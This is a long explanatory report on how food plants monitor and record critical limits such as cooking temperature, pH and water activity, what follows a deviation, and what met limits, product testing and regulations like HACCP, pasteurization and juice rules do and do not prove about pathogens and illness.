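The Almond Board of California (2026) applies the same caution in its surrogate guide. It accepts *E. faecium* for dry roasting and for moist air or steam treatment, but considers the strain only possibly suitable for infrared, microwave, radio-frequency or nonthermal treatments. Before anyone uses the strain to validate one of those treatments, the Board wants paired data comparing it with PT 30, or with a pathogen at least as resistant, on almonds in that process.

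## How are limits monitored and recorded, and what follows a missed limit?

An oven that met the study's conditions last month can fail to meet them today, so a plant with validated limits still has to measure every batch. The plant must choose an instrument, decide where to put it and how often to read it, and check its accuracy.

### Temperature and time

A plant should measure a roast's temperature at the center of a piece from the coldest part of the oven. FSIS warns that ovens have cold spots and that their temperatures can vary with the seasons. Newer smokehouses use moving dampers to redirect the air, which reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them. A plant may monitor the oven instead of the meat if its product and process are consistent and it has data linking the two temperatures. But if something goes wrong, the plant has no record of how hot the meat got.

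Some foods are too thin to measure with a temperature probe. For bacon, FSIS suggests cutting one slice twice as thick as the rest and measuring that, because if the thick slice is hot enough, the thinner ones should be too. If no such workaround is possible, as with some fried pork skins, the critical limit can be a color score or the number of pieces that look crisp all over. FSIS accepts this partly because it knows of no outbreaks from these products.

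Canners can't put a probe in every sealed can, so they measure the temperature of the steam or water around the cans. eCFR's *Thermally Processed, Commercially Sterile Products* (2018), the US federal rules for canned meat and poultry, requires a thermometer on each retort, the pressure vessel that heats the cans. Plants must test mercury thermometers against an accurate standard at installation and at least once a year. A separate device records the temperature, and chart recorders should do so at least once a minute. The recorder must agree with the thermometer to within 1°F and must never read higher, so any disagreement makes the process look cooler than it was. Workers also measure the temperature of the contents of the coldest can before each cycle, since a colder can takes longer to heat through.

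FDA proposed the same yearly minimum in 2007 for the canned foods it regulates, with more frequent tests if necessary. If a yearly test finds a thermometer reading 2°F too high, every batch since the previous test is in doubt. For other meat and poultry, the Code of Federal Regulations requires calibration on a schedule that the plant sets and must justify. If a plant checks its thermometers every morning, a failed check puts at most a day's production in doubt.

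Plants need only a good clock to monitor time. The canned-meat rules don't allow wristwatches, and if the clock doesn't show seconds, the plant must add at least a minute to each timed step. In equipment that moves the food along, speed determines how long the food is processed. Operators of continuous rotary retorts must check the speed at least every four hours, or use a recording device and check the device against a stopwatch once a shift.

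### pH and water activity

A pH meter measures the voltage between two electrodes in a sample. In the federal regulation's method for acidified foods, the operator sets the meter with a solution of pH 4.0 and checks it against a second solution, such as one of pH 7.0. The sample should be at about 25°C, and two readings of it should agree. Oil from food can coat the electrodes, so the operator should clean and reset the meter often.

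A jar of pickles needs more preparation. The operator drains it and measures the pH of the liquid, then blends the solids to a paste and measures that. The operator then mixes the two in their original proportions and measures the mixture. The reading for the solids shows whether the acid has reached the inside of the cucumbers. The plant must use a meter if the finished pH is above 4.0, but may use indicator paper if it is 4.0 or below. The regulation requires frequent testing but doesn't specify an interval.

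A water activity meter seals a small sample in a chamber and measures the humidity of the air inside once it settles. Operators check the meter with salt solutions of known water activity. Because each reading requires a sample and takes time, a plant can't follow water activity minute by minute as it can temperature. If a canned meat product depends on a maximum water activity, the plant must measure water activity and tell its inspector how and how often it will do so.

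### Charts and spot checks

If a worker probes the product every 30 minutes and a heater fails for ten minutes at a random time, the chance that a reading falls within the failure is one in three. A recorder that takes a reading every minute will catch the failure if its sensor is in the right place.

A person with a probe can look for the coldest piece, which a fixed sensor can't do. The canned-meat rules therefore combine human checks with fixed instruments. In a continuous rotary retort, someone reads the thermometer and the recorder when the first can enters, and should do so at least every 30 minutes after that. For a simple batch retort, reading both instruments once per load is enough.

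### How much margin to leave

If food must reach 165°F and the thermometer is accurate to within 1°F, a reading of 165°F could mean the food is at 164°F. FSIS therefore says to set the critical limit no lower than 166°F.

The same reasoning applies to acidity. According to the acidified-foods regulation, most pH meters are accurate to about 0.1 units, so a plant that must stay at or below pH 4.6 needs a reading of 4.5 or lower. With a meter accurate to 0.01, it could accept 4.59. The federal method also rounds pH to the nearest 0.05, so 4.62 would be reported as 4.60.

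The allowed error in measuring time can be large relative to the limit. According to Food Safety Magazine, the 2017 version of the FSIS cooking guideline called for time measurements accurate to within a minute. If a hold at 145°F is recorded as four minutes but lasts only three, the reduction falls from 6.5 logs to 4.9. At 160°F the poultry tables require less than half a minute, so a one-minute error could hide the fact that the product wasn't held at that temperature at all.

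Plants usually also set an operating target stricter than the limit, because pieces of food vary. Suppose the temperatures of the coldest pieces in a run follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°F. If the plant aims for an average of 166°F in those pieces, half of them will miss the limit. If it aims for 170°F, about one in 44 will, and at 172°F about one in 740. An operator who sees temperatures drifting down from 172°F to 169°F can turn up the heat without holding any product. But hotter meat is drier and weighs less, so the plant has a financial reason to keep the target low.

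### What goes in the record

The Code of Federal Regulations lists what a meat or poultry plant must write down, and eCFR gives a more detailed list for canned products:

| | Under a HACCP plan | Canned meat and poultry |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Actual times, temperatures or other values | For a batch retort: starting temperature, when the steam went on and off, actual processing time, paired thermometer and recorder readings |
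| Other entries | Calibrations, corrective actions, verification results, product name or lot | Product, container code and size, heating schedule, other critical factors such as maximum pH |
| Signature | The employee signs or initials each entry, with date and time | The person recording signs or initials each form |
| Review | Before shipment | Within one working day |
| Storage | One year if refrigerated, two if frozen, preserved or shelf-stable | Three years |

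Workers must make each entry in the records when the event happens. Before a product ships, a reviewer confirms that the records are complete, that the process met every critical limit, and that the plant dealt properly with any product affected by a deviation. The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the records, preferably with HACCP training, but this applies only "where practicable", so in a very small plant the same person may do both jobs. For the canned foods FDA regulates, a member of management with suitable training or experience must review the records within one working day and before shipment.

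A reviewer can spot a missing entry or a reading below the limit, but can't tell from the record whether the worker probed the right piece.

### Five recalls with good records

Five recalls of undercooked ready-to-eat poultry took place in the United States in 2016 and 2017. FSIS reports that in each case the plant had documents showing it had met its critical limit of 160°F or 165°F, but that some pieces may have gone on sale undercooked.

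Some of the problems came from how workers measured temperature. They had taken readings from pieces that weren't in the coldest spot, or had averaged several readings instead of recording the lowest. Three pieces at 170, 168 and 157°F average 165°F, so the record would show a pass. But with a z-value of 10°F, *Salmonella* in the coldest piece would die at only about a sixth of the rate at 165°F.

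Other problems occurred during cooking. Raw product was still partly frozen, conveyor belts ran faster than usual, or the oven was overloaded. Some product was held for less time and cooked in a cooler oven than normal. In one type of problem, bags of product were stacked in a water bath, so the water couldn't surround them. Each of these can leave some pieces colder than others, and the monitoring failed to find the colder ones. More frequent readings would have helped only if they included those pieces.

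A separate recall in 2017 had a simpler contributing cause, which was that the plant had completely failed to document its monitoring.

### Adding up the kill after a deviation

Suppose a plant heats small cuts of beef to 145°F and holds them there for four minutes, aiming for a 6.5-log reduction of *Salmonella*. The burner fails just as the meat reaches 145°F. A data logger in the center of the coldest piece has recorded the lowest temperature in each minute. The readings in this example are invented.

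FSIS advises the plant to check first whether the meat met another row of the time and temperature table. For instance, a product that missed 158°F is still safe to release if it spent 27 seconds at 154°F or above. By the log-linear formula, this beef would need about five minutes at 144°F or a little over six at 143°F. It spent only three minutes at or above 144°F and four at or above 143°F, so it met neither row.

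The next step is to add up the killing over the whole cook, including the warm-up and the cooling. Each minute at temperature T is worth

10^((T − 145)/z)

minutes at 145°F. This example uses a z-value of 10°F, close to the one behind the federal table.

| Minute | Temperature | Equivalent minutes at 145°F | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137°F | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 139°F | 0.25 | 0.41 |
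| 3 | 141°F | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 143°F | 0.63 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 144°F | 0.79 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 145°F | 1.00 | 3.23 |
| 7 | 144°F | 0.79 | 4.02 |
| 8 | 142°F | 0.50 | 4.52 |
| 9 | 139°F | 0.25 | 4.77 |
| 10 | 136°F | 0.13 | 4.90 |

Four minutes at 145°F give 6.5 logs, so 4.90 equivalent minutes give

6.5 × 4.90/4 ≈ 8.0 logs

The meat met the target, although it spent only one minute at 145°F. If a worker had taken a single reading in minute 6, the plant would have known that the meat reached 145°F but would not have had the other readings needed to calculate the total.

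Leaving out the minutes below 140°F, where the model is less reliable, reduces the total to 6.7 logs, and using a z-value of 8°F gives 7.0 logs. The batch still passes in both cases. But if the thermometer read 1°F too high, the total falls to 6.3 logs and the batch fails, so the plant would need to check the thermometer before relying on the total.

FSIS recommends getting help from a processing authority to choose the D- and z-values. It considers the default D-values in a widely used industry spreadsheet generally conservative for moist cooking, but not valid if the surface dried out. In the pilot-plant trials at 130°F, a similar calculation greatly overstated the kill, which is another reason for caution.

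### What happens to the product and the process

While someone works this out, the plant should hold the batch. If the calculation shows that the target wasn't reached, the plant can recook the product, test it, find other scientific support for its safety, or destroy it. FSIS advises recooking only if the first cook met the other conditions, including humidity and warm-up time. After a dry cook, surviving *Salmonella* may be more heat-resistant, and the agency knows of no research validating a recook in that case.

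A plant that tests samples should look for *Listeria* as well as *Salmonella*, and for *E. coli* O157:H7 in beef. *Salmonella* normally stands in for the others, but FSIS doesn't rely on that once the process no longer matches its supporting evidence. If a test finds any of them, the plant must recook or destroy the lot.

Canners and picklers have similar choices. If no HACCP plan or other documented procedure covers a deviation in a canned product, the plant can repeat the full heating schedule at once, switch to an alternative schedule already on file, or hold the cans for a processing authority to evaluate. Held cans can't ship until the inspection service approves. If an acidified food finishes above pH 4.6, the acidified-foods regulation requires the plant to reprocess it, heat it as a low-acid food, or set it aside for expert evaluation. If the evaluation doesn't show that the food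 is safe, the plant must reprocess or destroy it.

The plant also has to fix the process, even when the product turns out to be safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must find and remove the cause, bring the control point back under control, prevent a repeat, and keep harmful product off the market. In the beef example, this might mean repairing the burner, checking the next few batches closely and inspecting burners more often. Other common causes are power failures and overlapping pieces of product. Repeated deviations show that the plant can't control its process, and FSIS wants plants to trace even small ones because an uncorrected fault tends to come back more often and more severely.

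### Growth before the kill

The lethality sum counts only the bacteria killed, but bacteria can multiply in slowly warming meat before the heat starts killing them. FSIS therefore treats a warm-up longer than its six-hour limit as a separate deviation. But products that can't heat that fast, such as large hams and briskets, may use the cooking tables without the limit until better research exists.

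Any growth of *Salmonella* or *E. coli* increases the reduction that cooking must achieve. If a model predicts that *E. coli* O157:H7 grew by 3 logs in a roast, a recook has to achieve a 9.5-log reduction instead of 6.5. The 8.0-log reduction in the beef example would be enough for at most 1.5 logs of growth.

*Staphylococcus aureus* is a different problem because its toxin survives cooking. Raw meat usually carries about 100 cells per gram, or 2 logs, so 3 logs of growth would bring it to 5 logs. FSIS treats that as the lowest level that can cause illness, and it is a tenth of the figure in the sausage industry's guide. The agency recommends that plants limit growth to 2 logs. After a slow warm-up, though, it accepts any result below 3 logs from a validated model as evidence that no toxin formed. A batch that started at 2 logs and had 2.9 logs of predicted growth would pass, though it would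 be only 0.1 log below the level that can cause illness.

These models need the temperature history of the meat. For one model, the University of Wisconsin's Therm 2.0, FSIS recommends entering a reading at least every 30 minutes. The model covers temperatures only up to 110°F, where *S. aureus* grows fastest, so the plant enters 110°F for anything between 110 and 120°F and assumes no growth above 120°F. When cooking stops and restarts, plants often forget to include the first warm-up and the cooling in between. The six-hour clock starts again only if the first cooking achieved its full kill.

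If the model predicts 3 logs or more, the plant has to test for the toxin itself. A test for live *S. aureus* could be negative because cooking may have killed the bacteria after they had made enough toxin to cause illness.

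## What does a met limit prove about the pathogen?

Suppose the chart from a roast beef oven shows at least 145°F for four minutes. The chart is evidence about heat. To conclude that the beef won't make anyone ill, the plant also has to rely on five premises:

1. The thermometer was in the piece that got the least heat.
2. Heat kills the bacteria in this product as fast as it did in the supporting study.
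3. The raw meat carried no more bacteria than the worst case behind the required log reduction.
4. Nothing contaminates the meat after cooking.
5. The plant identified the right hazard.

A good study and a well-placed probe can answer the questions about heat. Neither shows how dirty the raw meat was, what touches the beef after it leaves the oven, or whether the plant overlooked another hazard.

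### Too little heat, or dirtier meat

The plants that recalled undercooked poultry in 2016 and 2017 had records showing that they had met their limits. Workers contributed to the recalls by taking the temperature of the wrong pieces.

The slow cook at 130°F failed for a different reason. The pilot plant's thermometers were accurate, but *Salmonella* died much more slowly than expected from the federal table. A dry oven can cause a similar shortfall in kill at the surface of the meat.

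Raw meat can also carry more bacteria than the regulator assumed. In FSIS's worst case for poultry, a 7-log cook leaves an average of about half a living *Salmonella* cell per portion. If a batch carried ten times as many *Salmonella* as that worst case, the same cook would leave about five per portion, and the temperature record would look identical. Investigators would struggle to prove this later, because plants rarely count the bacteria in raw meat before cooking. FSIS could not determine the bacterial count in the most contaminated sample from its ground beef survey.

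### Contamination after cooking

Between May and November 2024, *Listeria* in deli meat made 61 people ill in 19 US states. Sixty of them went to the hospital and ten died. Investigators traced the outbreak to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia.

FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) names inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor. Inspectors had recorded meat and fat left on equipment from the day before, condensation dripping onto exposed product or blown onto it by a fan, and broken flooring that could hold water. The review reports no fault in the cooking, but it doesn't state whether the plant had met its cooking limits.

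*Listeria* persists in damp areas of food plants and grows at temperatures as low as 34°F (1°C). A few cells that land on liverwurst after cooking can therefore multiply in the refrigerator, and a longer cooking time would not prevent this.

US rules give plants three ways to control *Listeria* on ready-to-eat meat. A plant can treat the product again after cooking and use something that slows growth, do only one of these, or rely on sanitation alone, as the Jarratt plant did. A second heat treatment can have its own validated time and temperature, but floor cleanliness has no comparable limit, so a plant can have perfect cooking charts while its floor is cracking.

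FSIS tested the plant's finished product every month, its highest routine frequency, and never found the contamination. If 1% of the packages had carried *Listeria*, there was about an 89% chance that twelve monthly samples would all test negative. An unopened package that Maryland officials collected from a shop proved the contamination. Boar's Head recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant indefinitely.

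The agency has since told inspectors to check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for warning signs such as condensation, roof leaks and cracked floors. It also asked its advisory committee, NACMCF, to recommend changes to the *Listeria* rules by 2026.

### A hazard outside the limit

A plant can fully control one hazard and still miss another. Before the 2021 outbreaks from Italian-style meats, the industry relied on drying times that were meant to control a parasite and that nobody had validated for *Salmonella*.

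Plans can also go out of date. Nyarugwe and Gough (2026), in *From Compliance to Capability*, argue that companies seldom re-examine a plan in detail once an outside auditor has accepted it, so old assumptions stay in place while products and equipment change. Both are consultants writing in a trade magazine, and they don't measure how often this causes illness.

In powdered infant formula, the neglected hazard may be *Clostridium botulinum*. In November 2025 the CDC alerted FDA to 13 cases of infant botulism among babies fed ByHeart formula. The final count was 48 infants in 17 states, with 28 confirmed cases and 20 probable. All 48 were hospitalized and none died. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), this was the first documented U.S. botulism outbreak that investigators attributed to infant formula.

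Botulism from canned food comes from toxin that forms in the can. In infant botulism, the baby swallows spores, which then grow and make toxin inside the body. Older children and adults with healthy digestive systems can usually swallow the same spores without harm. Milk powder is too dry for spores to grow but can still carry living ones, so limits that only prevent growth don't protect infants. Pasteurization kills *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, two other bacteria found in formula. But according to FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*, spores survive typical pasteurization, so a manufacturer could have flawless pasteurization records and still ship spores.

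It isn't known whether anything like that happened at ByHeart. Laboratories found *C. botulinum* in the formula and in organic whole milk powder, and some of the strains from the powder matched one from a sick infant. But FDA's inspections of ByHeart's plants and of the company that processed the milk found no other factor that could explain the outbreak. In 2026 four more infants fell ill after drinking another brand, Nara Organics, whose milk came from the same suppliers. FDA concluded that the two outbreaks had a common source, but at the end of August 2026 it didn't know where the milk had become contaminated. It hasn't reported whether ByHeart met its limits or whether the company's plan covered *C. botulinum*.

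FDA has asked international experts to assess the risk from spore-forming bacteria in formula. In July 2026 it also wrote to manufacturers about the risks to consider when they choose ingredients.

### Why testing the finished food isn't enough

Since a met limit leaves so much open, it is tempting to test the food itself. If a share p of the units in a lot is contaminated and a laboratory tests n units at random, the chance that every result is negative is

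(1 − p)ⁿ

With 60 samples and 1% contamination, that is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. The laboratory would miss the problem more often than it found it.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 60 samples miss it | Negative samples needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | About 30,000 |

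Food Safety Magazine's *BEYOND HACCP* (2002) uses rounded versions of these figures, 60 samples for 5% and 300 for 1%, to explain why the industry moved away from end-product testing. These figures hold only if the test detects every contaminated unit. If it detects 80% of contaminated units, testing 60 samples misses 1% contamination about 62% of the time.

Proper cooking is meant to reduce contamination far below any level in the table. If chicken started with the typical contamination FSIS found, about one portion in 55,000 would still contain the pathogen after a 7-log cook. To confirm that with 95% confidence, a plant would have to test about 165,000 portions without finding the pathogen, and it couldn't sell any of them.

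Testing is also slow. Results for *C. botulinum* in formula can take two weeks or more, while a thermometer shows at once that an oven has failed. It shows the failure even when the raw meat happens to be free of pathogens and every test of the finished food would come back negative.

### What testing adds

A single confirmed positive in cooked food proves that at least one premise was false, but not which one. Tests can therefore expose problems that monitoring can't, such as a dirty slicer or an ingredient nobody suspected.

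Product tests work best when contamination is common. ByHeart tested 36 samples of its formula after the outbreak, and six were positive. At that rate, 12 random samples would include at least one positive about 89% of the time, but the laboratory would have to test for *C. botulinum*, because a *Salmonella* test would miss it. FDA cautions that even a negative result for *C. botulinum* doesn't rule out its presence.

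Swabbing the plant can be more efficient than testing its products, because one dirty surface can contaminate thousands of packages. In late July 2024, FSIS took 81 samples at the Jarratt plant. All 20 product samples were negative. The only positive sample came from a pallet jack that had traveled between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. The agency is considering routine swabs, and it planned to test for all *Listeria* species rather than just the dangerous one. The other species grow in the same places, so finding them is a sign of poor sanitation.

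Combined results from many plants can show a trend. In fiscal year 2023, FSIS tested about 15,000 samples of ready-to-eat products, and 0.187% (about 28) were positive for *Listeria monocytogenes*. This national figure is useful, but it gives no assurance about any particular plant.

### The phosphatase test in milk

Dairies test pasteurized milk for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which gives more direct evidence that pathogens were killed than a temperature reading does. The enzyme occurs in raw milk and is slightly harder to destroy with heat than the bacteria that pasteurization is meant to kill, spores aside. Heating milk to 161°F (72°C) for 15 seconds, a standard process, destroys nearly all of the enzyme. A technician adds a chemical that any remaining enzyme turns into a colored or fluorescent substance. A strong signal means that some of the milk got too little heat or that raw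 milk leaked in afterwards.

All raw cow's milk contains the enzyme, so the technician doesn't have to find the rare contaminated carton, and the result takes minutes rather than days. Because the enzyme went through the pasteurizer in the milk, the test can also reveal faults that a thermometer misses. If a cracked plate lets one part of raw milk into every 1,000 parts of pasteurized milk, the temperature readings look normal, but the finished milk contains at least a thousandth of the original bacteria, so the process achieves no more than a 3-log reduction. Sensitive versions of the test can detect that much raw milk.

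The enzyme is still a proxy, and its absence doesn't rule out spores or *Listeria* from a dirty filling machine. If the raw milk was unusually contaminated, some pathogens could survive in milk that passes the test. The test can also give false alarms, because the enzyme can regain some activity in stored cream and some bacteria make heat-resistant phosphatases.

### Can a pathogen test be a legal standard?

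Raw meat and poultry have no equivalent of the phosphatase test, because the plant doesn't cook them. When FSIS introduced HACCP in 1996, it also set maximum rates of *Salmonella* in raw products, to check whether plants were controlling their processes. It could suspend inspection at a plant that failed three series of tests in a row, which would stop production there.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed these tests, which allowed no more than 7.5% of samples to be positive. As animallaw.info's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture* recounts, the company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but didn't explain how. It sued on the day FSIS was due to withdraw its inspectors.

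In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. According to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), the judges agreed that the *Salmonella* was in the meat when it arrived and did not come from unsanitary conditions in the plant. They held that the Federal Meat Inspection Act doesn't let the department regulate characteristics that raw materials had before a plant processed them.

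The ruling depended on the wording of a statute, but it also points to a limit on what the test can prove. A high rate of *Salmonella* in ground beef shows that the beef is contaminated, but not that the grinder contaminated it. Still, a grinder can choose its suppliers, and having to meet a standard gives it a reason to buy cleaner meat.

Since the ruling, FSIS has used failed tests as a reason to examine a plant more closely, but it doesn't suspend inspection for a failed standard alone. The poultry standards in force are also lenient. In a year, a plant may have up to 5 positives in 51 samples of whole chickens, 8 in 52 of chicken parts, or 13 in 52 of ground chicken. A plant can pass with *Salmonella* in a quarter of its ground chicken samples, and a sample counts as one positive whether it contains a few bacteria or thousands.

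In FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024), the agency proposed a different approach, partly because contamination had fallen under the existing standards without an observable fall in illness. Raw chicken and ground turkey would count as adulterated, and so be illegal to sell, if they met two conditions:

- at least 10 *Salmonella* of any type per gram, or per milliliter of the liquid used to rinse the sample; and
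- any detectable amount of a type on a short list of those most dangerous to people, such as Enteritidis and Typhimurium for chicken.

A chicken lot with 5 Enteritidis per gram would have passed, and so would one with 1,000 Salmonella of an unlisted type per gram. Plants would have had to hold each lot that FSIS tested until the results came back. FSIS estimated the cost to industry at $16.4 million a year and the benefits at $20.5 million, both with wide ranges.

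FSIS received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns. Commenters disputed the agency's legal authority to set such standards, its choice of levels and types, the science, and the burden on small producers. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), FSIS said it still supported the goal of reducing illness but wanted to reconsider its approach.

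A narrower rule is also on hold. It would treat raw breaded and stuffed chicken as adulterated if the chicken had at least one *Salmonella* per gram before stuffing and breading. Consumer Reports, the US consumer group, objected to the delay at a government meeting in January 2026, arguing that the rule would allow recalls before people fell ill. By June the department considered testing methods it had previously approved to be unsatisfactory because of false positives, according to Beach (2026) in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*.

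For now, FSIS is running a voluntary pilot, announced on June 26, 2026. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), plants that join can measure *Salmonella* at several points along the line (called biomapping in the industry) or adopt a validated critical control point for it. In return, they can ask to do less of the routine carcass testing that regulations require.

FSIS will also consider judging plants over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52, according to NCC Washington Report's *FSIS Launches Salmonella Biomapping Pilot for Poultry Processing Establishments* (2026). A shorter period shows improvement or decline sooner, but chance affects the result more. Assuming one sample a week, a plant whose ground chicken is positive 15% of the time, well inside the 25% limit, would fail by chance about 2% of the time over 52 weeks and about 12% of the time over 13 weeks.

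### HACCP without a killing step

Dean Cliver declared HACCP dead because control points had come to mean merely reducing a hazard, and he was thinking mainly of raw meat and poultry. He argued in IFT's magazine that no alternative to irradiation was certain to eliminate *E. coli* O157:H7 from raw ground beef or *Salmonella* from raw poultry. He wanted producers to irradiate these foods in their final sealed packages, which would also prevent recontamination before consumers opened them at home. He blamed irradiation's slow uptake on activists who frightened the public, regulators who wouldn't promote the method, and Congress, which complicated the safety tests by classing irradiation as an additive.

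Food Safety Magazine's 2002 article takes the opposite view, that some control points eliminate a hazard and others only reduce it or slow its growth. The hazard can remain even when a plant does everything right, though the risk is lower. The article also criticizes plants that move essential steps, such as cleaning slicers or cooling food quickly, into general hygiene programs until the metal detector is the only critical control point left.

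When FSIS considered requiring every poultry slaughter plant to treat *Salmonella* on incoming birds as a hazard reasonably likely to occur, small processors and trade associations objected that this was inconsistent with HACCP principles and would overwhelm small businesses. FSIS dropped the idea, partly because it found that research didn't support a limit on *Salmonella* in arriving flocks.

A partial reduction can still prevent illness. Suppose a portion of raw chicken carries 1,000 *Salmonella* and a treatment at the plant removes 2 logs, leaving 10. If cooking at home then achieves 5 logs, the expected number of survivors is tiny with or without the treatment. If cooking achieves only 2 logs, about 10 cells survive in untreated chicken, compared with 0.1 in treated chicken. The treatment therefore makes the most difference when the chicken is undercooked. But Cliver had a point about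 the name, because a met limit at that step is evidence of a 2-log reduction, not of chicken that is safe to eat. Only cooking makes it safe, and home cooks don't keep records of that step.

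## Have validated limits reduced illness?

Laboratory tests can show that heating milk to 161°F for 15 seconds kills *Salmonella*. To show that a rule requiring this treatment prevented illness, researchers also have to estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the rule. Even if the process works, a rule may prevent little illness because most plants already used the process, or because people catch the same infection from other foods.

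Researchers can't randomly assign a country's dairies to pasteurize or not, so they compare illness across foods, places or periods. These comparisons give clear evidence that canning and pasteurization reduced illness, less clear evidence for juice rules, and almost none for the 1996 US meat and poultry rule.

### Canned food

In 1919 botulism from canned California olives killed 15 people in several states. According to *Food safety and irradiation*, the outbreak led the industry to adopt a standard cooking process in 1923 that reduced botulism spores by 12 logs. Federal rules did not require one until 1973, so most of the benefit probably came from the process rather than the regulation.

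The best evidence for that benefit comes from the kinds of food that still cause botulism. *Foodborne Botulism in the United States, 1990–2000* (Sobel et al., 2004) lists home-canned food and Alaska Native foods as the leading causes. *Foodborne Botulism in Canada, 1985–2005* describes two incidents from commercial ready-to-eat meat that needed refrigeration but had been stored at room temperature.

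Home canning is a rough comparison group, since the spores are the same but nobody checks the cook's time and temperature. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many jars and cans people eat from and what was in them.

Total botulism cases are a poor measure of what canning rules achieved, because they include cases from food that wasn't made in canneries. The United States had 2,320 recorded cases from 1899 to 1990, or about 25 a year, according to *A Comprehensive Review with Future Insights on the Processing and Safety*. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017* gives 326 confirmed cases, or about 19 a year. The population grew a great deal in between, so the rate per person fell more than the yearly count. Deaths are also a misleading measure. Before artificial ventilation and intensive care were available, half of botulism patients died, so deaths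 would have fallen even if canning had never improved.

Commercially canned food has also caused botulism since then. *Human Botulism in France, 1875–2016* describes two outbreaks, in 1972 and 1984, in which canned asparagus from Spain caused five cases and three deaths.

### Raw and pasteurized milk

Pasteurization became routine in the United States in the early twentieth century, and infant deaths and diseases associated with raw milk fell sharply. Sanitation also improved in other ways during that period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decline was due to pasteurization. But some people still drink raw milk, so researchers can compare it directly with pasteurized milk.

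Costard, Espejo and colleagues (2017), in *Outbreak-Related Disease Burden Associated with Consumption of Unpasteurized Cow's Milk and Cheese*, used data from 87 US outbreaks from 2009 to 2014. They scaled up the number of laboratory-confirmed illnesses to account for untested or unreported cases, then divided by the estimated number of servings.

| Milk and cheese, 2009–2014 | Unpasteurized | Pasteurized |
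|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 76 | 11 |
| Confirmed illnesses | 648 | 102 |
| Hospitalizations | 128 | 87 |
| Estimated illnesses per billion servings | 92 | 0.11 |

Per serving, unpasteurized dairy products caused about 840 times as many illnesses and 45 times as many hospitalizations as pasteurized ones. The 840 is a rough estimate, since changing only the adjustment for unreported *Salmonella* cases moves it between about 710 and 1,050. The researchers also assumed that people who consume raw dairy products never consume pasteurized ones. An earlier study, covering 1993 to 2006, compared outbreaks per pound instead and found a ratio of about 150.

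In *Recent Trends in Unpasteurized Fluid Milk Outbreaks, Legalization, and Consumption*, Whitehead and Lake (2018) are more optimistic about raw milk, calculating that its outbreak rate has fallen by 74% since 2005, after adjusting for growth in population and consumption. Even if Costard's estimate reflected none of that decline, a ratio of 840 would only fall to about 220.

States that allowed the sale of raw milk had 3.2 times as many outbreaks linked to it as states that prohibited its sale, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.6, according to Koski, Kisselburgh and colleagues (2022) in *Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk*. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, such as how many people live near a dairy farm, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

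*Listeria* is the exception to the pattern. In Costard's data, it caused 10 of the 11 outbreaks and all 87 hospitalizations from pasteurized products, mostly through cheese. Pasteurization kills *Listeria*, but the bacterium can contaminate cheese during any of the many later steps in cheesemaking, much as it can contaminate liverwurst after cooking.

A failure at a large dairy can also reach many people. Koski and colleagues counted only nine outbreaks from pasteurized milk between 1998 and 2018, but these made 2,133 people ill, an average of 237 per outbreak. The 202 outbreaks from raw milk averaged 13 illnesses.

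### Juice before and after the 2001 rule

FDA's juice rule, with its 5-log requirement, took effect in stages between January 2002 and January 2004, starting with large businesses. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) reviewed 21 outbreaks reported to the CDC. The illness totals for the first two periods come from multiplying their averages.

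| Period | Outbreaks | Outbreaks per year | Illnesses | Illnesses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 8 | 2.0 | About 190 | 48 |
| 1999–2001 | 7 | 2.3 | About 630 | 210 |
| 2002–2005 | 6 | 1.5 | 543 | 136 |

The number of outbreaks fell after the rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule worked. At the earlier rate of 15 outbreaks in seven years, chance alone would produce six or fewer in four years about a quarter of the time. Average illnesses per year rose slightly after the rule, from 118 in 1995–2001. The CDC began asking states for reports more actively in 1998, so it may have missed more outbreaks before then, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

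The details of the six later outbreaks tell more than the totals. Laboratories identified a pathogen in three:

- In 2003, 144 people caught the parasite *Cryptosporidium* from cider that a producer had treated with ozone. Investigators judged the treatment insufficient.
- In 2004, cider made 213 people ill. The orchard sold only to consumers, so the rule didn't apply.
- In 2005, unpasteurized orange juice gave 152 people *Salmonella*. The producer had a validated HACCP plan but wasn't following it.

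None of these juices was pasteurized or came from a plant that was meeting the rule. The other three outbreaks involved cider that campers made themselves, a suspected chemical that probably got into the juice at a school, and a pasteurized juice with high levels of yeast. This suggests that the rule works where plants follow it, though six outbreaks are weak evidence.

In 2000, orange juice gave 88 people *Salmonella* although the plant that pressed it had a plan with a validated 5-log reduction. Part of that reduction came from treating the outside of the fruit, which could miss bacteria inside it. The juice then traveled to a second plant for mixing and bottling, and bacteria could also get in on the way.

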